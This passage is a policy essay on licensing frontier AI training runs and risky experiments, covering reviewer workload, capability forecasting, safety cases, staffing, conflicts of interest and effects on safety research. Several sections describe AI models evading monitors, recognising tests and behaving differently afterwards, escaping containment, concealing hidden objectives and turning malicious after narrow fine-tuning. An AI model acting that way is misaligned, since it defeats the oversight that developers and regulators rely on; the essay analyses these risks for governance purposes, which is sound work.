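A licensing authority's workload depends mostly on how the law defines an experiment. A small office could probably keep up if only frontier training runs needed permission. If AI companies also needed permission for ordinary small experiments, they might submit hundreds of thousands of applications a year.

### Counting the large runs

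By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the EU's threshold for "systemic risk". It couldn't rule out that another 22 had also reached the threshold. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so Epoch had to infer some of the figures from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A licensing authority could ask applicants for the figure instead of estimating it.

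Fewer models pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, but their number is growing fast. The first model Epoch AI placed above it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 such models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. That is roughly 20 new models in 2026 and nearly 70 a year for the rest of the decade. The total for 2030 could be as low as 61 if investment stalls, or as high as 528 if it booms. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the lower EU threshold by the end of 2028.

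Both forecasts probably understate the number of applications. Epoch leaves out models that the public never hears about, though failed runs and internal models would have needed licences too. It also counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, while an authority might want a second application before a large round of reinforcement learning. But even double Epoch's figure for 2026 would be about 40 applications, fewer than the 53 new and renewed licences the HFEA considered last year.

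### Counting everything else

AI companies spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6% of it on final training runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because they tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

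AI companies don't publish how many experiments they run, but a rough guess is possible. If each experiment used one H100 chip for 40 hours at $2.50 an hour, it would cost $100. OpenAI could then run 450,000 of them in a year with 1% of its other $4.5 billion. The 1% is an assumption, but even 0.1% would pay for 45,000 experiments at one company. Anthropic's records also suggest large numbers. The company compiled a sample of about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

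The law should exempt nearly all of this work. Licensing only a short list of dangerous experiments would exempt most of it, but if even 1% of those 450,000 experiments were on the list, one company would have to submit 4,500 applications a year.

### Eighteen reviewers or 1,800?

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Five companies each submit 4 large runs and 20 dangerous-capability projects a year. Each review takes 30 reviewer-days, and each reviewer works 200 days a year.

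5 × (4 + 20) = 120 applications

120 × 30 ÷ 200 = 18 reviewers

With 18 reviewers, the authority would be much smaller than the HFEA. If it received a hundred times as many applications, it would need 1,800 reviewers. That would make it a large agency, and the government might not find enough qualified people to staff it.

The assumption of four large runs per company fits Epoch's projection of about 20 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. The 20 dangerous-capability projects are a guess. Thirty reviewer-days may be too few, judging by METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on that assessment, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. If four people worked on it full time, it took 220 reviewer-days. METR examined how much AI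 was speeding up the company's research, which is a much broader question than whether one protocol is safe. A licence review should therefore take less time, but perhaps still more than 30 reviewer-days.

### Why a busy office falls behind

Eighteen reviewers would fall behind, even though they would have exactly enough hours for a year's applications. Applications would arrive unevenly, and some would take much longer than 30 days to review. Reviewers can't save spare hours from a quiet month for a busy one, so each busy month would add to a backlog they would never have time to clear.

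A standard queueing model shows how much the spare time matters. Suppose each company has its own team of reviewers, who work together on one application at a time. The company's 24 applications arrive at random over 200 working days, and the length of a review varies widely around the average. A team of four finishes 4/30 of an application a day when it is busy. The average time from application to decision is then one divided by the gap between the team's daily capacity and the daily arrivals:

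1 ÷ (4/30 − 24/200) = 75 working days

The review takes only 7.5 of those days. The application spends the other 67.5 waiting for the team to reach it.

| Reviewers, all five teams | Share of their time in use | Average review, working days | Average time to a decision, working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100% | 8.3 | Keeps growing |
| 20 | 90% | 7.5 | 75 |
| 25 | 72% | 6 | 21 |
| 30 | 60% | 5 | 12.5 |

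Increasing the number of reviewers from 20 to 25 cuts the average time by about 70%. But the 25 reviewers would have nothing to review for more than a quarter of their time, and a finance ministry looking for savings might well cut the extra posts that keep the queue short.

Sharing reviewers between companies would also help. If any of the five four-person teams could take the next application from any company, the average wait would fall from 75 working days to about 19 with no new hires, but reviewers would know each company less well. All of these waits would probably be longer in practice, because companies often respond to one another's progress and so would tend to apply at around the same time.

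### Twelve weeks is a long time in AI

The HFEA takes an average of 60 working days, or 12 weeks, to get from inspection to decision. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on 18 November 2026, was the company's fourth new model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The four models may share much of their pretraining, so four releases don't necessarily mean four full training runs. Still, a protocol that describes a company's latest model could easily be out of date before a committee approved it.

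The delay matters least for a large run that the company has planned well in advance. Belfield notes that the most capable systems take months to train and need a large fraction of a company's computing power. If a company decides in January to start a run in June, it can apply in February, get an answer in May and lose no time. If the answer is late, the company can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

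However, the company may not have a settled design in February. Developers prepare for a final run with smaller experimental ones, often called "derisking runs" according to Epoch AI, and the results may change the plan. The authority would have to approve a range of designs or handle last-minute changes.

Review delays a chain of small experiments much more, because the result of each one determines what the researcher tries next. Fifteen eight-hour experiments run one after another, day and night, take five days. With a 12-week review before each, they take 180 weeks, or almost three and a half years. Even if reviewers answered every application within one working day and the experiments ran overnight, the chain would take three weeks. If the experiments were independent, the researcher could submit all 15 to the authority together and wait only once.

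### When software chooses the next experiment

AI is making these chains faster. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of the company's research AI does, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, IT之家 reports. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic was assessing its own product and used Claude models to do the grading, but the growth over six months is large.

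METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, arguing that the company would also have bought more computing power to test the extra ideas. His explanation is no more reassuring for a licensing authority, because more computing power for experiments probably means more experiments to review.

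*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best measurement of how well AI chooses experiments. It tested 20 models on eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting pretraining data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second AI, which was the same for every model, wrote the code and ran each experiment on a single H100 chip. A run ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same AI assistant, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

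The best human needed 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5, the top performer, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At the recent rate, it almost doubles during a 12-week review. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary.

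The gains are narrower than they appear from these numbers. The quality of the models' final results has not accelerated similarly and still doubles about every 15 months. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, which is closer to real research, the two models they tried became about half as efficient. TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. The experts were also better than the models at telling a real improvement from noise.

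Even if the experiments were unoriginal, an authority would struggle with their number and speed. The second experiment doesn't exist until the first has finished, so a developer can't describe it in an application before then. Reviewing an experiment would also cost far more than running it. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts' pay, 30 eight-hour days of review would cost $28,560, about a hundred times the price of an entire Opus 5.5 run.

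A step would also be hard to define. One model in TasteVal, Claude Fable 5.1, tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn let a single agent design and carry out the work, it did about three times as many training runs as the pair of AIs had. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that agents also hand dozens of tasks to other agents. In August, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents. A person who had to approve even a tiny share of these one by one would soon start approving them without reading them.

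Some people want AI research to slow down and would welcome the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown. But a queue is a poor way to get one, because it delays careful, useful experiments as long as reckless ones, and the length of the delay depends on the authority's budget rather than the danger.

### Deadlines and tacit approval

With a legal deadline, applicants know when to expect an answer and the authority has a reason to ask for more staff, but the deadline doesn't itself provide them. In the queueing example, an authority with 20 reviewers would miss a 30-day deadline for about three-quarters of its applications, and one with 25 would still miss it for more than a third. Officials under pressure might also skim the difficult cases, or reject applications as incomplete to restart the clock.

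Under tacit approval, which the EU uses for some real-world tests, an application is approved if the authority misses its deadline, so a late review doesn't delay the applicant. This would also shorten the queue in the example, but only by approving experiments that nobody had finished reviewing. A developer could deliberately cause this by submitting many harmless applications just before a dangerous one. Tacit approval might be reasonable for renewing a licence with a clean record and no changes. But a first experiment with a new danger should not begin until the authority approves it, and the authority should have to explain publicly why it missed the deadline.

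### Fewer and larger permissions

For example, a class licence could cover every use of a standard test of hacking ability, provided the test runs on machines that an inspector has confirmed are offline and is logged the same way each time. If 16 of each company's 20 dangerous-capability projects fitted an existing class, the number of applications in the example would fall from 120 to 40 and the minimum staff from 18 to 6.

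The same test may be riskier next year, because a test environment that contained one model may not contain its successor. Class licences for AI should therefore expire quickly, or cover only models below a stated level of ability. This would give the authority more work each time a much stronger model arrives, which is probably when it will be busiest.

A licence for the whole programme makes more sense for chains of experiments. The authority could license an automated search for better training methods once, with a fixed computation budget, no internet access and complete logs, and let the agents choose each experiment. The licence would also list stop conditions, which are results that pause the work until the authority reviews it again. One might be finding a method that halves the computation needed to reach a given pretraining loss. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast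 how strong a model will be after pretraining, so this condition would give some warning of what the method could do in a larger run.

TasteVal already works a little like this, with fixed budgets and software that blocks the tested model from running experiments itself. In one variant, which made the model think for longer between experiments, Claude Opus 5.0 often wrote down numerical predictions and its own criteria for abandoning an experiment. A licence could require agents to record these every time, so that inspectors could compare them with the results.

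The weakness of a programme licence is that the authority has to think of the right stop conditions in advance. Surprises will be common, since the models in TasteVal have closed only about half the gap between a naive guess at an experiment's result and the best possible prediction. The conditions also need to trigger automatically wherever possible. OpenAI's staff failed to act on early warning signs, so a condition such as "stop if anything worrying happens" would offer little protection. If the programme is broad enough, granting the licence also amounts to licensing the company.

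Under delegated amendments, an approved person at the company could allow small changes on the same day, such as a different dataset or a few more runs, while larger changes would go back to the authority. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Such evaluators could decide quickly without reporting to the project's managers. But they might become too friendly with the researchers, and many small amendments can add up to a different experiment. The authority would need to audit a sample of their decisions and keep control over any change that gave a model more computation than the licence allowed, more access to outside systems or more dangerous training data.

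### Letting software read first

With automated first review, software would read every application, clear the harmless ones and send the rest to people. TasteVal has a small-scale example, an AI monitor that checks each experiment's description against the rules before the coding agent sees it. Anthropic screens its agents' actions similarly. One system checks actions before they happen, and in August it blocked roughly one in 47,000. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers.

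Nobody could manage at that scale without software. However, the published numbers show how much the systems flagged, not how many dangerous actions they missed. A company could also reword an application until the software cleared it, and a reviewer built from the applicant's own model might share its blind spots. To measure the errors, the authority could have people review a random sample of cleared applications and could secretly submit some deliberately dangerous applications.

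Software could still greatly reduce the number of reviewers needed. If it cleared 90% of 12,000 applications, reviewing the other 1,200 would take 180 people under the earlier assumptions, and checking a random 2% of the cleared ones would take about 32 more. The total of about 212 is far below the 1,800 needed to review every application, although the authority would still need spare staff to keep the queue short.

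A government could also avoid most of the reviewing by limiting the total amount of research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check these disclosures, and shift much of that power away from research that makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on that research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Reviewers wouldn't need to read protocols, and companies could choose which experiments to drop without waiting for an answer. But small tests of dangerous capabilities would fit easily under any cap.

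## Who could judge an application, and on what evidence?

When the HFEA's committee considered Kathy Niakan's gene-editing plan in 2016, it knew roughly what could go wrong. The method might fail and waste the embryos, but the experiment would end within 14 days. Reviewers of a frontier training run would have to approve it before anyone could describe its most important result, the model's abilities, so they would depend on the developer's forecasts.

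### What a developer can predict

Developers can forecast pretraining loss fairly well. They train several small models, plot the loss against the computation and extend the curve. In the simplest version, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by the same proportion each time the computation grows tenfold. Suppose that part is 0.40 at 10²² FLOP, 0.32 at 10²³ and 0.256 at 10²⁴, so it falls by a fifth each time. The forecast for 10²⁶ is then:

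0.256 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.164

These numbers are invented, but real forecasts use the same reasoning, which works only while the developer's methods stay much the same. Someone who extended OpenAI's 2022–2025 trend would have expected its loss to fall by about 0.02 in the ten months after February 2026. At the faster rate that Cotra and Denain measured, it would fall by 0.13. OpenAI knew what it had changed and may have forecast the larger drop, but an authority relying on public data would have greatly underestimated it.

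Reviewers would care more about what the model can do, which is harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamines 46 tasks from an earlier study and finds that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction, or stayed low and then jumped. A licensing authority would have the most trouble with sudden jumps, because tests on small models can't predict them.

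*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also finds that the relationship between loss and ability isn't always predictable. However, models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities if they were trained on the same mix of data. Reviewers could therefore trust a forecast for a larger version of an existing model more than one for a model trained on very different data.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 7,000 model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) to estimate how well the best models do for a given amount of pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a curve meant to lie above 98% of the models' scores, then checked it against later models. On four benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. At 10²⁴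 FLOP of pretraining, the curve was at 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

An estimate of the best achievable score is useful to a licensing authority, which needs to know how capable a model could become, not how capable an average one would be. But none of the six benchmarks tests hacking, and an error of two percentage points could double the share of models above the curve, from 2% to 4%. The mathematics curve also kept rising as newer models came out. Zhang and colleagues checked their curves only within the range of computation that earlier models had covered, and a frontier run may go beyond it.

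Forecasts improve once there are some results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier ones and from detailed loss measurements. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard forecasting method. But the network can't help with a decision made before training starts, because it needs scores from the model's own training.

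Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out the effects of later training, as Kaplan points out. Ivanov estimates how much this matters for models whose weights anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of ability rose over time about half as fast as the best open models' scores (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure whether the same is true of the leading companies' closed models. If it is, a loss that looked safe in one year's application might mean a considerably more capable model the next year.

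Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI published its loss figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. His claim is too strong for some ordinary benchmarks, but it seems about right for the abilities that would most worry a licensing authority.

### A safety case for a training run

If reviewers can't know what the model will be able to do, the developer has to show that the run will be safe anyway. It could do this with a safety case, which consists of a main claim, smaller claims that together support it, and evidence for each smaller claim. Because some of the evidence will turn out to be wrong, each claim should also have a condition that stops the run.

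Suppose a developer wants to train a model that it expects to be better than any existing one. The main claim of its safety case might be that nobody outside the company will suffer severe harm from the training or testing.

| Claim | Evidence | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| The model's dangerous abilities will stay close to the forecast | Small training runs; tests of the previous model | A checkpoint passes an agreed score on hacking or weapons tests |
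| The model can't reach outside systems | Network inspection; attempts by a hired team to break out | The model makes an unexplained outside connection |
| Staff will notice if the model tries to do harm | Trials in which testers plant bad behaviour and count how much of it the monitors catch | The monitors miss more than an agreed share |
| Nobody can steal the weights | Attempted thefts by a hired team | An intruder reaches the machines that store them |
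| Staff will stop the run in time | Unannounced drills | Staff take longer than the agreed time |

The last claim is easy to forget. At OpenAI, staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, but testing went ahead.

The third step is probably the weakest, because the developer has to test its monitors on existing models and hope that they also work on a more capable one. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by former OpenAI safety employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warns that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called this kind of monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Models have also begun to recognise when someone is testing them, so a model might behave well in the trials and badly afterwards.

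The developer could try to show that its training won't teach the model bad habits, but researchers are only starting to measure this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a way to calculate which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. It notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject.

The claims also depend on one another more than the table suggests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is much more capable than forecast, a 10% chance that it can get out, and a 10% chance that the monitors miss it. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But a model that is much more capable than forecast is also more likely to get out and evade the monitors. If each of those two chances rises to 50% in that case, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is 25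 times as high. A reviewer should ask what happens to the other claims if the first one is wrong.

### Why approval should come in stages

Drug regulators deal with uncertainty by letting companies find out a little at a time. As Carpenter and Ezell describe, Phase I trials check basic toxicity in healthy people, and Phases II and III then test safety and effectiveness in patients. A frontier training run could also need a new approval at several points:

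- before the main run starts, based on the small runs
- after 10% of the planned computation
- at the end of pretraining
- before each large round of reinforcement learning
- before anyone gives the model tools or internet access for dangerous-capability tests

If the largest preparatory run used 10²⁴ FLOP and the main run will use 10²⁶, the first forecast has to extrapolate over a hundredfold increase in computation. After 10% of the main run, the developer has to extrapolate over only a tenfold increase and can also use the model's own scores. If the results are far from the forecast, the authority finds out while most of the computation remains.

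Zhang and colleagues found that models straight out of pretraining scored close to their potential on tests of knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. To avoid underestimating a half-trained model, testers would therefore need to give a copy of each checkpoint some further training before testing it. The main run could continue in the meantime, up to a limit set in the licence.

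The authority would also have to know about every test. Drug companies must register a new drug before studying it in people, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the regulator sees the results at roughly the same time as the company. An AI developer could privately test a checkpoint ten times and submit only the most reassuring result. The licence should therefore list the tests in advance and require complete logs of all of them.

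Under staged approval, the company has spent most of the money by the last stage, and officials who have already approved four earlier stages may find it hard to refuse. Fixing the stopping scores at the beginning, when less is at stake, would help. Stopping a run leaves the weights intact, so the licence should specify whether the company must delete them or store them offline.

One decision at the start is quicker and probably good enough for a small test with familiar risks, but for a frontier run it would mean making the whole decision when everyone knows the least.

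### Do governments have enough experts?

Of the government bodies that could judge these applications, the UK's AISI has the strongest testing record that ministers have described in public. Baroness Lloyd said in January 2026 that it had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). That is more than one a month since the institute opened in late 2023. She credited close collaboration with AI companies for making the tests possible.

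AISI also has plenty of money by the standards of British regulators. By September 2024 the government had allocated it £400 million up to the end of the decade, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). Spread evenly over six years, this would be about £67 million a year, almost ten times the HFEA's operating income. AISI could afford many more reviewers than the 18 that the previous section's example needed at minimum.

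The problem is bigger in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based but CAISI's budget is only $15 million. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers, but its job, like that of the other two bodies, has been to examine models and companies' practices, not to approve training runs in advance. Approving a run requires judging a forecast, and people who are good at finding out what a model can do may be less good at that.

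Money for salaries doesn't guarantee that the right people will apply. AI companies can offer shares that may become very valuable, and their researchers can work on the most advanced models. A job at a licensing authority would have one advantage over an ordinary government job, because staff would see what several rival companies were doing.

### Should AISI become the regulator?

In a paper written with people from industry, academia and civil society, the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) recommends establishing AISI in law as an independent body without regulatory powers. AISI would develop tests and standards, and support outside assessors who examine companies' models and safety practices. The TBI compares it with the National Physical Laboratory, which people trust for its technical work and doesn't regulate anyone.

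The main argument against letting AISI license experiments is that companies would trust it less. They let AISI examine their models and talk to it fairly openly because it can't punish them. If the same staff could refuse a licence, a company's lawyers would probably want to approve every answer. The TBI also thinks that companies should be responsible for showing that their own systems are safe, so AISI shouldn't have to do all the testing itself.

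ControlAI, by contrast, would turn AISI into the regulator. One argument for this is that voluntary access is least reliable when it matters most, because a company with alarming results has the strongest reason to withhold them. A separate regulator would also have to hire from the same small group of experts as AISI. The HFEA inspects laboratories and decides on their licences, and leading embryologists still speak well of it.

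The TBI's case also depends partly on its view in 2024 that frontier systems posed limited risks to national security, which didn't yet justify restrictive rules. That view is much harder to defend after the break-ins of 2026. The paper accepts that a new regulator for frontier AI may eventually be needed, and reports disagreement about how soon.

As a reasonable compromise, AISI could test the checkpoints and write a technical opinion, and a separate licensing committee could decide on the application. This would preserve some of the companies' trust in AISI, but probably not all of it, because they would know that the opinion was going to the committee. The law would then have to guarantee AISI's access to the checkpoints.

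### Most of the experts have worked for the applicants

The careers of the three former OpenAI employees show how small this field is. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. Jasmine Wang interned at OpenAI, led a team at AISI, and returned to OpenAI in 2025 to help run its safety-case programme. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI companies' models. An authority seeking reviewers for an OpenAI safety case would want candidates like these, but all three have worked for OpenAI.

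Outside evaluators are close to the companies too. Apollo has announced a pilot with OpenAI that could lead to evaluators working inside the company, and its December paper has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. Working together probably makes Apollo's staff better at their jobs, but it could also make them reluctant to write something that would end the relationship.

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations of its rules on handling information. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. According to ABC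 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to their letter, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and then accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes.

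Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and senior people at OpenAI supported the work. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its specific reasons and the researchers are defending their own reputations. Both accounts could be partly true. The letter says that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation, so someone could have broken a rule that was unclear at the time.

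Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators. Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with are already afraid. They want OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

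A licensing law could make it illegal to punish an employee for giving the authority truthful information about an application, and could require the authority to keep that information confidential. Without these protections, reviewers would hear mostly from people the applicant had chosen. The company could still dismiss someone who gave its secrets to a newspaper.

### Choosing the committee

A strict rule on conflicts of interest would exclude anyone who had recently worked for the applicant or owned its shares. Korbak could then review Google's applications but not OpenAI's, and perhaps not Anthropic's. The rule would also have to exclude competitors' employees, because they might gain from a refusal. Reviewers might also be lenient with a company they hoped to join later, so the authority would need to impose a waiting period before they could work there. Each of these rules would make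 it harder to recruit reviewers.

It would be easier to let experts with conflicts of interest give evidence but not vote, much as American biosafety committees do. Academics, retired engineers and AISI staff could then make up the technical half of the voting members.

The other half could be lay people. Though they couldn't judge whether a test of the monitors was well designed, they could tell whether the applicant had answered a reviewer's objection or avoided it. They are also as qualified as any engineer to decide how much risk the public should bear for the sake of a better model. The committee that considered Niakan's application had a bishop as its deputy chair and dealt competently with stem cells and CRISPR. Lay members might follow whichever expert sounds most confident, so they would need their own technical adviser, as HFEA committees have their own lawyer.

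Trade secrets are a more practical problem, because reviewers may need to see training code and data that would be very valuable to a competitor. Reviewers could read this material in a secure room at the company, on machines that don't allow copying, and take away only notes that an official has checked. The company could ask the authority to leave details out of the published decision, but the authority should have the final say, because otherwise the company could remove the most important evidence.

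### Could an AI system do the judging?

An AI reviewer could read all of a developer's training code, compare it with the protocol and search the logs for tests missing from the application. A human committee would not have time for this. Human reviewers may also own shares in AI companies or want a job at one, such as OpenAI, after they leave the authority, and an AI reviewer would not have these conflicts of interest.

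But the best models come from the companies that would be applying. If Anthropic's model reviewed an application from Anthropic, nobody could be sure it wasn't biased in the company's favour, and a rival's model might have the opposite bias. The authority could run models from several companies on its own computers and examine any disagreements closely. Even then, the models might all miss the same fault, especially if their developers had trained them on similar data.

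The harder task is judging whether the evidence is good enough. In TasteVal, human experts were better than the models at telling a real improvement from noise, and reviewers would need that skill to interpret a checkpoint test. For now it makes sense to have AI systems look for reasons to refuse an application, because people can check whether a reported fault is real. An AI system's assurance that there are no faults is much harder to check, so a person should still have to sign the licence.

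## Would licensing hold back safety research or move risky work elsewhere?

Researchers usually have to build a deceptive AI model to find out whether a test can catch one, because real cases are hard to recognise and a test that finds nothing may be a bad test. Licensing dangerous-capability research would therefore require many AI safety researchers to apply for licences and wait for approval.

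### Models trained to misbehave

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it. They then asked four teams that didn't know the goal to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and couldn't see its weights or training data, failed. This result helps anyone deciding how much access an inspector needs, and it could not have come from studying a well-behaved model.

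*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, reports an accidental discovery. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect went away when the training requests said that the insecure code was for a class.

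A law that required a licence for training a model to deceive its supervisors would cover the first experiment but not the second, because Betley and colleagues didn't expect their model to turn malicious.

People who want to exempt safety research can argue that requiring licenses for a list of dangerous experiments would slow that research more than work on capabilities. A company trying to make its models more capable mostly uses harmless text and ordinary tasks, so it would rarely need permission, while people studying deception and weapons advice would need it all the time. If capability research continues at full speed while safety research waits, the law could leave everyone less safe.

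But almost any dangerous experiment can count as safety research. An exemption for safety work would have covered the tests in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems. The scientists who made bird flu spread between ferrets also said they were helping to prevent a pandemic, and they may well have been right.

Basing the exemption on the conditions of the experiment would make more sense than basing it on the purpose. A project might need no licence if the model is no more capable than ones anyone can already download, has no tools or connections that would let it act outside the laboratory, and doesn't learn anything about making weapons. Small studies of deception could then go ahead at once, while Anthropic's hacking tests would still need permission. Researchers would lose some time when repeating a result on a frontier model. They often have to do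 this because a method that catches a weak model may not catch a strong one.

### What waiting for permission costs

Medical researchers have measured some of the delay and extra work that prior review causes. In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board must approve most research on people. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes the review of one low-risk study at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Getting through the reviews took 19 months and about 4,680 hours of staff time, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

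The committees also disagreed about the same study. One exempted it, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

This was only one study, and it may have been a worse case than usual, since Green and colleagues chose to write about it. A national AI authority would also avoid the main problem, which was asking 43 committees the same question. If AI companies and universities each had their own committee, as in American biology, the disagreement could easily return.

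Abandoned projects are much harder to count, since a scientist who never applies leaves no record. The 2014 pause on American pathogen research offers limited evidence of them, because it diverted money from two projects that had already passed peer review.

Licensing would probably burden small groups most. Suppose an application takes 200 hours to prepare and a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year. A company with 20 dangerous-capability projects would spend 4,000 hours on paperwork, the work of two and a half full-time employees, which a company the size of OpenAI would hardly notice. A university group of four people with four projects would spend 800 hours, an eighth of its working time. Smith, who generally favours licensing, warns that excessive requirements could entrench a few powerful companies.

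An authority could reduce the burden on small groups by charging them nothing, helping them with the forms and letting them reuse an approved protocol. It could do less about the delay. A doctoral student with three years of funding can't easily wait three months for approval, while a large company can move its staff to another project.

### The first fight over cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, is a good test of whether a government can review research without holding it back. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has tried to do this.

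In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter warning that talks on new kinds of encryption at its upcoming conference might break the law on arms exports. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

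One of the speakers was Martin Hellman of Stanford, who had helped invent the principles behind modern encryption. He had earlier asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, but its staff wouldn't tell him. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports that the university's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend him, but warned that Hellman would have to serve any jail sentence himself. Hellman presented his students' work himself because a long court case would have been harder on them. The government took no action.

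The following year the patent office ordered George Davida, an engineering professor in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device he had invented secret or risk two years in prison. It gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. After a public row, it withdrew the order within months.

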